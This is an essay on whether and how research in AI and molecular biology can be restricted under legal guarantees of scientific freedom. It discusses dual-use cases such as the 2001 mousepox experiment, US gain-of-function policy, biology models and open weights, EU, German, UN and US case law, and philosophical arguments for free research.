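# Restricting research in AI and molecular biology under the right to freedom of the arts and sciences

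## Dual-use research and why AI and molecular biology are singled out

Freedom of science is the legal and moral claim to choose research questions, pursue them and publish the results without interference. The constitutions of Germany, Italy and Spain protect it, as does Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also protects freedom of the arts. The claim is hardest to uphold when well-intentioned research could help others kill large numbers of people. Much of the current debate about such research concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular biology, the study of life at the level of DNA, proteins and other molecules.

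A case from 2001 shows the difficulty. Australian scientists altered the mousepox virus while looking for a way to control mice, which breed into plagues in Australia. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all its wars (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). If someone made the same change to smallpox, the smallpox vaccine might fail too. The team published its results. The Australian government leaned towards publication, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising how dangerous it was. Critics thought the paper could only do harm. Other experts credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough. A second group at the same institution thought nobody should have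 tried the experiment, because the result was predictable.

Dual-use research is done for a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results or products to do serious harm. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the phrase "dual use dilemma" entered the life sciences with a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. Lawyers often use "dual use" to mean that a thing has both civilian and military uses. That sense fits poorly here because an army may use a finding to protect people, while a civilian may use the same finding to commit murder.

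Weapons research falls outside the definition of dual-use research because its purpose is harm. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, so there is little case for protecting such work as free inquiry. But a programme's purpose can be hard for outsiders to determine, because defending against a pathogen and weaponising it may begin with much the same experiments.

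Research that harms its own subjects is a different problem from dual-use research, though the literature sometimes conflates the two. *Biolaw and the 'Dual-Use Dilemma'* (Colussi, 2015) lists as dual-use the experiments of Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. But those experiments wronged their subjects whether or not anyone later misused the findings. Research ethics committees exist to prevent that kind of wrong, and *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) describes how they review researchers' duties towards participants. The mousepox experiment had no human participants. The people it might endanger were outside the study, had not consented to the risk, and could not be asked.

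### Three routes to harm

Harm can come from a laboratory accident, from deliberate misuse, or from the spread of information that nobody can take back. Each calls for a different kind of rule, and some of these rules restrict the freedom to do science more than others.

Research can cause harm even when nobody intends it. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Salloch writes that the main reason was a series of mishaps in which laboratories exposed people to pathogens or contaminated their samples. Biosafety rules address this risk through containment, training and protective equipment. They can be expensive, but they mostly leave scientists free to choose their research questions.

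Deliberate misuse requires someone with a motive, the means and enough skill. In the autumn of 2001, an attacker mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to US senators and media figures; 22 people fell ill and five died. The usual safeguards against misuse are biosecurity measures such as locks, inventories and background checks, which restrict who may work with a biological agent more than what anyone may find out about it.

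An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, an idea Lewis and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone still has to act on the information to cause harm, so this route also usually ends in deliberate misuse. It deserves separate treatment because no dangerous material has to leave the laboratory. A government can lock up or destroy a vial but not a published result, and by the time someone sets out to misuse the result, the original scientists have no say in how it is used. Rules against this kind of harm therefore have to apply before publication or before the experiment, where they conflict directly with freedom of science.

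Information can be hazardous without being technical. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples: Japan took the international repudiation of biological weapons between the wars as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and al-Qaeda began its own programme after hearing US officials worry about bioterrorism. The hazard also depends on who might learn the information and what they already know. A finding that adds little to the textbooks carries little hazard, even if its subject is alarming. Secrecy can also backfire, because a public dispute over whether to suppress a paper draws attention to it.

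Much of the dispute in biology is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as a virus's ability to spread more easily. Taken literally, the term also covers much harmless work, such as engineering a bacterium to make a drug. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* (Warmbrod, 2023) finds no standard definition shared by scientists. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) keeps the broad meaning but limits its concern to work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

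The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since defined a category of "dangerous gain-of-function research" that the government will not fund. Research falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. The policy counts an information hazard among the possible harms, so a project could in principle fall under the funding ban because of what people would learn from it.

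### From a computer file to an organism

A biology model is an AI model trained on biological data, such as genomes or proteins, to predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, and can write new stretches of DNA much as a chatbot writes new sentences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used Evo models to compose whole genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting phages proved viable in the laboratory. It also reports that no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory testing.

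A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks in many subjects, including biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that general language models would mainly make existing knowledge accessible to more people, while biological design tools would mainly extend what the most skilled people could do. This distinction was useful in 2023 but has since blurred. Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, has designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that they work.

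An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. The term refers only to how a developer releases a model, not to what the model can do, so a biology model or a frontier model may or may not be open-weight. When a company keeps the weights and offers the model through a website, it can refuse a request or close an account. Once it has released the weights, it can no longer do either, and in practice it cannot undo the release.

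Open release is common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers had not been holding back the riskier ones.

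Biology models, however, produce text. Before a designed genome can infect anything, a supplier or a benchtop machine has to synthesize the DNA, and someone has to turn that DNA into a living, functioning thing in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because every design must go through it to become a physical molecule. The laboratory stage depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, and experiments have so far given conflicting results on how much AI helps with it. Producing a new sequence is also much easier than producing a new disease, because a dangerous pathogen must combine several properties that are difficult to achieve.

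US policy draws the line in the same place. The July 2026 prohibition covers a plan to make an agent that meets the definition, whether or not a computer designed the agent. It exempts purely computational work, even the design of novel biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as "of concern".

That line may shift. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a series of machines that do some of the laboratory work themselves. The first, Adam, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments with robots and revised its conclusions. King is enthusiastic about such systems but warns that they could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

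### Why these two fields

The debate about dual use began with nuclear physics, and comparing the two fields helps explain why molecular biology is singled out. Colussi, drawing on the 2004 National Research Council report, writes that the materials for a nuclear weapon do not occur in nature in usable form, are hard to produce and need experts to handle them, whereas pathogens occur in nature, reproduce, and take less expertise to work with. Lewis and colleagues add that even perfect knowledge of bomb design would be useful only to an organisation on the scale of a state.

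A government that controls fissile material has a second line of defence if the physics becomes public. As Satyanarayana (2011) observed in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, governments still guard nuclear science closely, whereas life scientists routinely publish their work. Controlling materials is much less effective in biology, so a regulator who wants control has to restrict knowledge, which freedom of science protects.

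The equipment has spread as well. Around 2000, reading DNA was slow and expensive and writing it had barely begun; Warmbrod describes both as now cheap and available worldwide. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, pointed to student teams that compete to build biological devices and to hobbyists who work in garages, and doubted that professional codes, export controls or classification would do much to restrain people outside the profession. Unlike most other dangerous products, pathogens can also spread from person to person, which is why Sandbrink expects AI to worsen the worst case more in biology than in chemistry, where a poison harms only those directly exposed to it.

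Still, misusing biology is harder than it can sound. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, had a virologist with a doctorate leading its biological weapons work, but that work failed. Sandbrink attributes the failure largely to missing knowledge and practical skill. The case supports both sides, since it shows that the barrier was high and that it was of a kind AI might lower.

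The nuclear comparison only partly fits AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, so governments can control training much as they control uranium. But the finished model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. AI is also dual-use outside the life sciences. For example, a model built for drug discovery was able to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. And because AI is used for a growing part of biological design, rules for either field soon affect the other.

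### A label that covers almost everything

Many scientists reply that this argument would apply to far too much research. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, defined dual-use research as legitimate life science that could yield information open to misuse. Warmbrod writes that almost all scientific research could fit that description, and the board had to add a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", for work that one can reasonably expect to be open to direct misapplication. Narrower wording does not remove the difficulty, because the same information can help or harm. The information that tells a doctor the right dose of a drug can also show a poisoner the lethal one. Uses can also be hard to foresee. Metallurgy was a foundation for nuclear weapons, which early metallurgists could hardly have predicted. To predict misuse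 well, a reviewer would need what *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017) calls "extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors".

The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in 2015 that the dual-use label had failed to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny, which was its only purpose. Newer labels attract the same complaint. Nine days after the US policy of July 2026 came out, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's categories were so broad that they would impede the country's response to infectious disease.

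The objection is right that the dual-use label is little help in deciding whether to stop a project. But some projects are riskier than others, and Warmbrod, who holds that all life-science technology is potentially dual-use, places the risks along a spectrum. An estimate of where a particular project lies on that spectrum could justify restricting it. The crude method is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so that a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. Evans thinks this leaves too much out, because the benefit and the danger both depend on more than the research itself. A study of a virus leads to a vaccine only if manufacturers, regulators and clinics all do their part, and someone who wants to misuse the study needs skills and equipment that it does not supply.

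WHO, in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such work, and that many researchers may not notice when their own work has dual-use potential. Salloch writes that there are usually options between full permission and a complete ban. A funder can refuse money, a journal can leave out a detail, and a developer can limit who uses a model.

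Restricting research in AI and molecular biology raises four questions. Which research, if any, may be restricted? Who may restrict it: a legislature, a funder, a publisher, a company or scientists themselves? What form may the restriction take, from a condition on a grant to a criminal prohibition? How much must those imposing it show about the danger, and about what the restriction would achieve, before they interfere with a protected freedom?

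## What the right to freedom of science protects

Guarantees of freedom of science differ in whom they protect, which authorities they bind and what reasons for interference they allow. A German professor and an American hobbyist who ran the same experiment would therefore have very different legal claims if their governments tried to stop them.

### Article 13 and its only judgment

Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and "academic freedom shall be respected". The Charter's official explanation, which appears on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights page *Article 13*, derives the right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. People must exercise it with regard to human dignity, and governments may limit it for the same reasons that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows them to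 limit expression. These include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health. A government worried about an engineered virus could invoke all four. The Charter requires courts to take the explanation into account, although it is not itself law.

Since 2009 the Charter has had the same legal force as the EU treaties. It always binds the EU's own institutions, so any EU law on AI or biotechnology has to comply with Article 13. National governments have to comply only when they are implementing EU law. If a country banned an experiment under purely domestic law, the scientist might have no claim under the Charter and would have to rely on the national constitution or on the European Convention, which does not mention science. In 2025, however, the president of the European Commission promised to write freedom of scientific research into an EU law. *Mapping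 Article 13* (Kosta and Müller-Elmau, 2026) points out that such a law could bring many domestic disputes under the Charter.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on Article 13 only once, in Commission v Hungary (2020). In 2017, Hungary had changed its law so that universities from outside Europe could keep teaching there only if the government signed a treaty with their home state and they also taught students in that state. Kende and Puskás (2021), in *Case C-66/18 Comm'n v. Hungary (C.J.E.U.)*, count 24 foreign university programmes in Hungary at the time. The law hit the Central European University (CEU) especially hard. Its founder, George Soros, was at odds with the government. Hungary argued that CEU only had to meet some legal obligations and that its staff remained free to do science.

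The Court could apply the Charter because Hungary had broken its World Trade Organization commitments on educational services, which form part of EU law. In the passages collected in FRA's *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment* (2020), the Court held that the new rules could deprive universities of the "autonomous organisational structure" they need for research and teaching. It found that this limited academic freedom and that the rules did not serve the public interests Hungary had put forward. Kosta and Müller-Elmau find at least three elements of academic freedom in the judgment: an individual freedom linked to expression, a right of institutions to govern themselves, and a duty of the state to protect universities' autonomy from threats of any origin. That duty would presumably cover threats from a wealthy donor or a foreign government.

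The judgment gives limited guidance on dual-use research because it concerned a university's ability to operate, not anyone's choice of experiment, and rested on the second sentence of Article 13. The Court has not yet explained what "free of constraint" means for a laboratory. Kovács (2024), in *Academic freedom in Europe*, also reports a concern about relying on trade law. A government that closed a public university might break no market rule, and the EU might then have no way to respond. The ruling came too late for CEU to return to Hungary, but it established that a government can violate the freedom without forbidding any research, by making it impossible for the institution to operate.

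### How Germany limits a right with no written limits

Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lists limits on free expression but none on research. Its first paragraph protects free expression, and its second names general laws, the protection of young people and personal honour as limits. The third paragraph reads "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free", and adds only that teachers must remain loyal to the constitution.

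German courts also define research broadly, as a serious and systematic attempt to discover the truth. The right protects the choice of question and method, the research itself, and the evaluation and publication of the results.

The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1971 that the freedom of the arts has limits, even though none are written down. A dead actor's adopted son had won an order against the publication of Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, which had a character modelled on the actor. The court let the order stand. According to *Urteilsauszüge* (Arzt, 2013), a collection of extracts from judgments, judges must resolve a conflict between artistic freedom and a person's constitutionally protected personality by reference to the values of the Basic Law itself. By the same reasoning, a legislature may restrict research to protect something else that the constitution protects, such as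 life, health or property, but not just to save money or spare the public's feelings.

A 2010 case showed how this works for risky research. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged changes to the Genetic Engineering Act. One change created a register, partly public online, of the places where people grew or released genetically modified organisms. Another required anyone handling approved modified products to take precautions against their spread, and a third dealt with the compensation growers owed neighbours whose crops they contaminated. The changes also widened the Act's definitions to cover the accidental offspring of plants from an approved field trial. Saxony-Anhalt argued that the resulting threat of liability would make such trials very difficult, perhaps impossible, for research institutes.

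The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld every provision. It agreed that the duty to take precautions interfered with researchers' freedom to choose their questions and methods and to carry out their projects. But the duty protected human life and health, other people's property and livelihoods, and the natural environment, all of which have constitutional status. The court considered the register a minor burden on research.

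The Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature considerable discretion. According to its press release on the ruling, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the court reasoned that a genetic change may be impossible to reverse once the organism is in the environment. Since nobody yet knew the long-term consequences, the legislature had a "particular duty of care", which extended to future generations.

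Bickenbach sharply criticized this reasoning in *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens* (roughly, "the freedom to create knowledge in order to reduce the burden of not knowing"). He objected that the court had accepted massive interference with science because of an assumed "basic risk", without asking for evidence that the plants were actually dangerous. He saw the ruling as typical of a court that had come to regard risky conduct as undesirable and therefore less worthy of protection. The position he attacks is somewhat circular. Research is how people find out the consequences, so if ignorance of them justifies restricting research, the restriction might remain justified indefinitely.

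His criticism is strongest against a ban, and the 2010 ruling did not uphold one. The rules governed where and how people used modified organisms and did not limit what they could study. The court also noted that the precautionary duty did not require absolute safety, because such a requirement could amount to banning products that the law allowed. Citing the case to support forbidding an experiment outright therefore goes beyond what the court decided. But the case does show that a court applying one of the world's strongest guarantees of free research will accept uncertain, irreversible harm as a reason to restrict research.

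### The UN covenant and the neighbouring rights

The guarantee with the widest geographical reach is in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that most states have joined. Under Article 15(3), governments undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so American scientists cannot rely on it at home.

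The UN committee that monitors the covenant set out its interpretation in General Comment 25 (2020). Such comments are not binding, but governments and courts often take guidance from them. In the committee's view, researchers should be free from undue influence on their judgment and able to set the aims and methods of their work, cooperate with colleagues abroad, and withdraw from a project that goes against their conscience. States may limit these freedoms, but any limit must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right, and serve the general welfare in a democratic society. The committee puts a strict burden on the state to justify limits on the content of research. It accepts that governments may take precautions against unacceptable harm before the science is settled, but warns them not to use precaution to block beneficial progress.

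Article 15 also grants rights to people who are not scientists, and the different rights are easy to confuse. Suppose a government forbids a virologist to do an experiment, closes her institute, punishes her for complaining in a newspaper, and withholds a new vaccine from part of the population. The ban on the experiment restricts freedom of science. Closing the institute restricts academic freedom, which covers scholars' professional freedom to research, teach and publish, and the self-government of their institutions. Punishing her for the complaint restricts freedom of expression, which she has in common with every other citizen, whether or not she is right. Withholding the vaccine affects the right to science, the human right of everyone to take part in science and share in its benefits.

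Kovács treats academic freedom and the right to science as two parts of freedom of science, and the difference between them determines who can go to court. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, treats academic freedom as a special form of free expression. It gives academics more protection than ordinary speakers, but only when they speak within their own field. In one case, a Turkish professor of constitutional law was ordered to pay damages for harshly criticising his country's constitutional judges, and the court found that this violated his rights.

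Freedom of expression is an awkward basis for protecting laboratory work. As Kovács observes, scientists running a survey or a clinical trial are rarely expressing anything. The European Court nevertheless insists on careful scrutiny of any restriction on academics' freedom to do research, though it has never fully explained why. Scientists in Europe therefore do not have to persuade a judge that an experiment is a kind of speech, whereas American scientists probably do.

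### Whether an experiment is speech

The US Constitution mentions science only where it lets Congress grant copyrights and patents, so researchers who want constitutional protection must rely mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Publishing a result is plainly speech. People have disputed whether the experiment that produced it is also speech since the 1970s, when the first recombinant DNA experiments raised fears like those about AI and biology today.

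One argument is that an experiment can itself convey a message. The Supreme Court already protects some conduct, such as flag burning, for this reason. In 2015 the technology site Motherboard reported a talk by Alta Charo, a bioethicist and law professor, who asked whether someone who fertilises an egg in a laboratory might be making a statement that there is no need for a deity. She also asked whether a government could still ban glowing rabbits on moral grounds if people made them to challenge conventional morality. The argument may work for such cases, but they are rare, because most scientists do experiments to find something out, with no audience in mind. It would also be strange to give an experiment meant to provoke people more protection than one meant to find a vaccine.

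James Ferguson argued for much broader protection in a 1979 article in the *Cornell Law Review*. He reasoned that if the government stops a line of research, it also suppresses the data and ideas the research would have produced, and so restrains speech before anyone can speak. According to Motherboard, Ferguson concluded that sweeping restrictions on science almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and that the government probably could not ban genetic engineering if it proved reasonably safe.

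But almost any rule reduces what somebody could learn. In Zemel v. Rusk (1965), a man who wanted to visit Cuba to inform himself about conditions there challenged a government ban on such travel. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. If it did, even a law against burglary could be challenged for keeping facts from the public. Ferguson's position has gained some support since. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Court treated both creating and disseminating information as speech. But that case concerned the sale of pharmacy records for marketing, which is very different from growing a virus.

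No Supreme Court ruling settles the matter, partly because, as Motherboard noted in 2015, the federal government had mostly avoided outright bans and instead cut or paused funding, which gives scientists much less to sue over. If a case did arise, much would depend on the rule's purpose. A ban on an experiment because of what people might learn from it looks like censorship and could face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US law. A containment rule that applies whatever the scientist hopes to discover would be much easier to defend. Ferguson's argument seems right about bans of the first kind but badly overstated about containment rules.

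### Why the arts and sciences share an article

The constitutions of Italy, Greece, Estonia, Croatia and several other EU countries also protect the arts and sciences together. The German clause goes back to the Weimar constitution of 1919, which declared art, science and their teaching free. Germans were also prominent in drafting the Charter. Roman Herzog, a former German president and former head of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the convention that wrote it. According to Kovács, the convention's members disagreed substantially over whether to include academic freedom, and Herzog and his colleagues played a significant part in the debate. Article 13 resembles the German clause, but the convention did not regard the article as an expression of German law.

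A better reason than habit for protecting the arts and sciences together is that officials have no special ability to tell a good painting from a bad one or a true theory from a false one. Both fields depend on standards that practitioners work out among themselves. Governments that ignored this have tended to damage both at once. In Nazi Germany the state removed modern paintings from museums as "degenerate", while physicists allied with the regime campaigned against relativity as "Jewish".

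Because the right pairs science with the arts, it protects doing research as well as communicating it. In the extracts that Arzt reproduces, the German court held in 1971 that artistic freedom covers creating a work as well as presenting and distributing it. The scientific equivalents are the experiment and the paper. A government therefore interferes with the freedom if it allows a risky experiment but suppresses the result, or if it forbids the experiment but lets anyone discuss it.

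Art also needs no practical use to deserve protection, and it would be odd to ask more of science when the same sentence protects both. Kosta and Müller-Elmau draw on German constitutional thinking to suggest that Article 13 calls into question the idea that science is essentially a means to economic and political ends. A scientist who is merely curious has the same freedom as one who promises a cure, though the promise may still matter when a judge later weighs a project's benefits against its dangers.

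Protecting artists and scientists in one article gives them the same kind of right, but a government may still have much better reasons to regulate a virology laboratory than an artist's studio. A novel can defame someone, but it is very unlikely to show a reader how to cause an epidemic.

### Hard cases

Every difficult case raises the questions of whether the freedom covers the activity and whether the government may limit it anyway. In 1984 the German court considered the case of Harald Naegeli, an artist who had sprayed figures on buildings in Zurich without permission. It held that artistic freedom does not extend to damaging other people's property, so it did not need to weigh his art against the owners' rights. Some German lawyers have proposed a similar approach to science, in which irresponsible research would fall outside the freedom altogether. Governments would then no longer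 have to justify restricting it. People disagree about which dual-use experiments are irresponsible, and this approach would settle that disagreement by definition. It seems better to treat the work as protected and require the government to give reasons for restricting it.

Company laboratories have a good claim to protection. Protection under German law depends mainly on what people are doing, so it can cover researchers in private firms. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court applied academic freedom to the precautionary rules except where they concerned only commercial or comparable activity. A firm's scientists are doing research when they study how a modified plant resists drought, but growing the plant for sale is business, which the Charter protects under a separate article that leaves governments more room to regulate. Training a frontier AI model could count as either. A company's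 claim is weaker if it keeps its research secret. Kovács counts an institution as academic only if it aims to produce knowledge that is open to scientific criticism, which a firm that never publishes does not do. Such a firm might have freedom of research without the self-government that universities won in Commission v Hungary. The state may inspect its premises and license its products like those of any other company, but banning it from investigating a subject would need much the same justification as banning a university from doing so.

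An amateur biologist has a good claim to freedom of science, though a weaker one to academic freedom. The UN committee's General Comment 25 expressly includes "citizen science", research by ordinary people. According to the texts that FRA collects, Poland's constitution guarantees freedom of research to everyone, and a Latvian statute gives any person the right to carry out scientific activity. The European Court of Human Rights focuses on professionals, but it has also protected János Kenedi, a Hungarian dissident whom the communist authorities had kept out of organised education for political reasons. He later sought documents on the secret services for a historical study, and the court ruled in his favour. Protection depends on whether the amateur is seriously trying to find something out, which someone following the instructions in a hobby kit may not be doing.

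Limiting amateurs is easier. Germany allows genetic engineering only in registered or licensed facilities, so a person who edits bacteria in a kitchen breaks the law, however good the science. The rule applies equally to professors and hobbyists, but a professor already has access to such a facility and a hobbyist may not. A safety rule that hardly affects a university can therefore end amateur work altogether. Courts could reasonably accept that for organisms that might infect people, but it is harder to justify for harmless ones, particularly if there is no community laboratory nearby.

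The right probably does not protect research when an AI system chooses its own questions and does the work unaided. Article 13 says that research shall be free without specifying whose, so a lawyer might argue that it protects the activity no matter who or what performs it. That argument is weak, because the official explanation bases the right on freedom of thought and expression and ties it to human dignity, and no court has recognised an AI system as a holder of rights. Courts have ruled similarly on patents. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an AI system could not be an inventor, because British patent law requires a person.

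People who use an AI system or want to read its results still have rights. A company that uses an AI system to look for antibiotics is doing research with an instrument, and a ban would restrict the company's scientists. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but allowed the developer to invoke its users' right to receive information. The less humans are involved in choosing the research question, the more the case for protection depends on other people's right to receive the results. If no human chose the question, a government could stop a dangerous experiment without stopping any person's inquiry, which would make the restriction easier to justify. Suppressing results that the system had already produced would be harder to justify, because it would keep them from people who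 want to read them.

The case of Steve Kurtz shows how little these distinctions may help someone under investigation. Kurtz taught art at the University at Buffalo and belonged to Critical Art Ensemble, a group that made exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 he woke to find that his wife had died in her sleep, and called for help. Emergency responders noticed laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures in the house. Federal agents then searched it in protective suits and held Kurtz for questioning on suspicion of bioterrorism. His wife had died of heart failure, and the bacteria were harmless. He had been using them for artworks about genetically modified food and the history of germ warfare.

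In Germany, and wherever the Charter applied, Kurtz could have claimed protection as an artist without having to prove that he was also a scientist. In the United States, his exhibitions were clearly speech, but whether the right protected keeping bacteria at home was as unsettled as it was for any other experiment. Neither kind of protection would have exempted him from ordinary rules on obtaining biological material. A US law on biological weapons exempts possession that is reasonably justified by "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose. A university laboratory's affiliation is almost enough to show such a purpose, while an artist who keeps cultures at home has to explain more.

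Prosecutors never charged Kurtz under that law. A grand jury instead indicted him for mail and wire fraud over about $250 worth of bacteria. The charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered the cultures and passed them to Kurtz against the supplier's terms. Because the charges concerned how Kurtz got the bacteria, the court never had to decide whether his work with them was protected. In 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment, finding that the facts alleged did not amount to a crime. By then Kurtz had spent almost four years under prosecution, and Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $500 fine.

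## Reasons for keeping science free, and where they stop

Constitutions and treaties guarantee freedom of research, but few state the reason for it. The reason matters when someone proposes an exception. For example, a ban on work that could never lead to a cure does little harm if research is free so that scientists can find cures, but it does as much harm as any other ban if research is free because people are entitled to pursue their curiosity.

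The philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2012) thinks debates about scientific freedom have stalled because people have lost sight of the reasons for it. He writes that the words "free research" make some people think first of Galileo and others of Mengele, the doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz. His earlier *Scientific freedom* (2010) examines two arguments for this freedom, one about how people make discoveries and one about what citizens of a democracy need to know. It concludes that both depend on conditions that may not hold, and that people must weigh them against competing interests each time they use them. Two other common arguments appeal to the benefits of science and to each person's right to try to understand the world.

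### Benefit

Most people who give a reason for keeping science free mention its benefits. John Sulston, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist whose institute sequenced a third of the human genome, writes in his foreword to *Scientific Freedom* (Giordano, Coggon and Cappato, 2012) that science produces useful things and helps people understand the human condition. He concludes that because both matter greatly to human wellbeing, freedom in the practice of science does too.

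Wilholt (2012) points out in *Die Freiheit der Forschung* ("the freedom of research") that the value of knowledge gives a community a reason to support research, but not yet a reason to leave it free. A health ministry could agree that vaccines save millions of lives and still decide what every virologist studies. An argument for freedom based on the benefits of research also has to show that scientists produce more of those benefits when they make their own choices.

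On its own, the argument from benefit is a good reason to spend public money on science, but it lets the government choose the questions. It can also apply to secret commercial research, since a drug cures patients whether or not the manufacturer published its early experiments. But anyone who defends research by its consequences has to count the bad ones too. In *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?*, the philosopher Michael Dummett considers the practical consequences of science more important than the knowledge it produces, and his most striking example is nuclear weapons.

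### Discovery

In 1711 Nicolas Gundling, a philosopher and jurist, shocked Prussian academics by calling for complete freedom of teaching and research. The summit of truth rises among rocks and shrubs of opinion, he told them, and even the most diligent climber slips. If the authorities trampled everyone who stumbled, nobody would reach the top. Wilholt (2006), in *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research*, treats this lecture as an early version of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

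1. People have a strong interest in new knowledge.
2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which projects will produce it.
3. Scientists should therefore try many approaches, including some that look unpromising.
4. Scientists who choose their own projects will try a wider range of approaches than scientists who follow a plan.

So a community that wants knowledge should let its scientists choose.

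The best-known support for the second premise comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that no person, nation or age is infallible, so an opinion that everyone rejects may still be true, and suppressing it may deprive humanity of the chance to correct an error. Similarly, a project that most experts consider hopeless may turn out to be groundbreaking.

In January 1945, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses relativity might have. They could not name any, though the theory was forty years old. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *The Republic of Science* that Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, so nobody could have guided his work towards a practical goal.

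The story supports Polanyi's argument less than he thought. By January 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project knew very well what they were building, but the project was secret, so Polanyi and Russell did not know about it. Consequences that nobody can foresee when a field begins become easier to foresee as the work approaches an application. For example, a scientist who sets out to make a virus spread more easily has a fair idea of what success would mean.

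Polanyi supported the fourth premise with the example of a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the team can do no better than that person could alone. The fastest method is to let them all work in sight of one another, so that each piece someone places shows the others what to try next. Scientists can use published results in the same way. Wilholt adds an incentive, taken from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Credit goes to whoever finds something first, so an ambitious scientist has a reason to leave a crowded approach for a neglected one.

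Polanyi opposed British scientists who wanted to plan research for the public good, but his evidence that planning fails is fairly thin. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. The lists were vague, the man who had proposed them called them "rather disappointing", and the universities seem to have ignored them. Polanyi thought this proved that a central authority cannot effectively improve on scientists' own choices, but the episode shows only that one committee, with no power to enforce its advice, achieved little. Wilholt thinks the argument doesn't need Polanyi's strong claim, only the premise that planners are fallible and can plan only so much.

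Even the strong claim gives little reason to oppose a ban. Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," just after mentioning that the Soviet Union stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. He was arguing that governments cannot steer science towards useful results, but a government that forbids a dangerous experiment only needs to stop research, which Polanyi admitted it could do.

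Wilholt finds the argument from discovery most convincing as a defence of scientists' freedom to choose their methods. It is a weaker defence of their freedom to choose questions, because industrial laboratories and targeted programmes have produced plenty of innovation on topics set by others. He adds that a very narrow question also leaves little choice of method. The argument can also support a claim to public money when the public has a strong interest in the knowledge. But free choice becomes unrealistic as projects get more expensive. Only a few space missions can fly, so somebody has to select them, and the situation is similar for training frontier AI models. Wilholt also notes that a freedom justified in this way can never be worth more to a community than the knowledge it produces.

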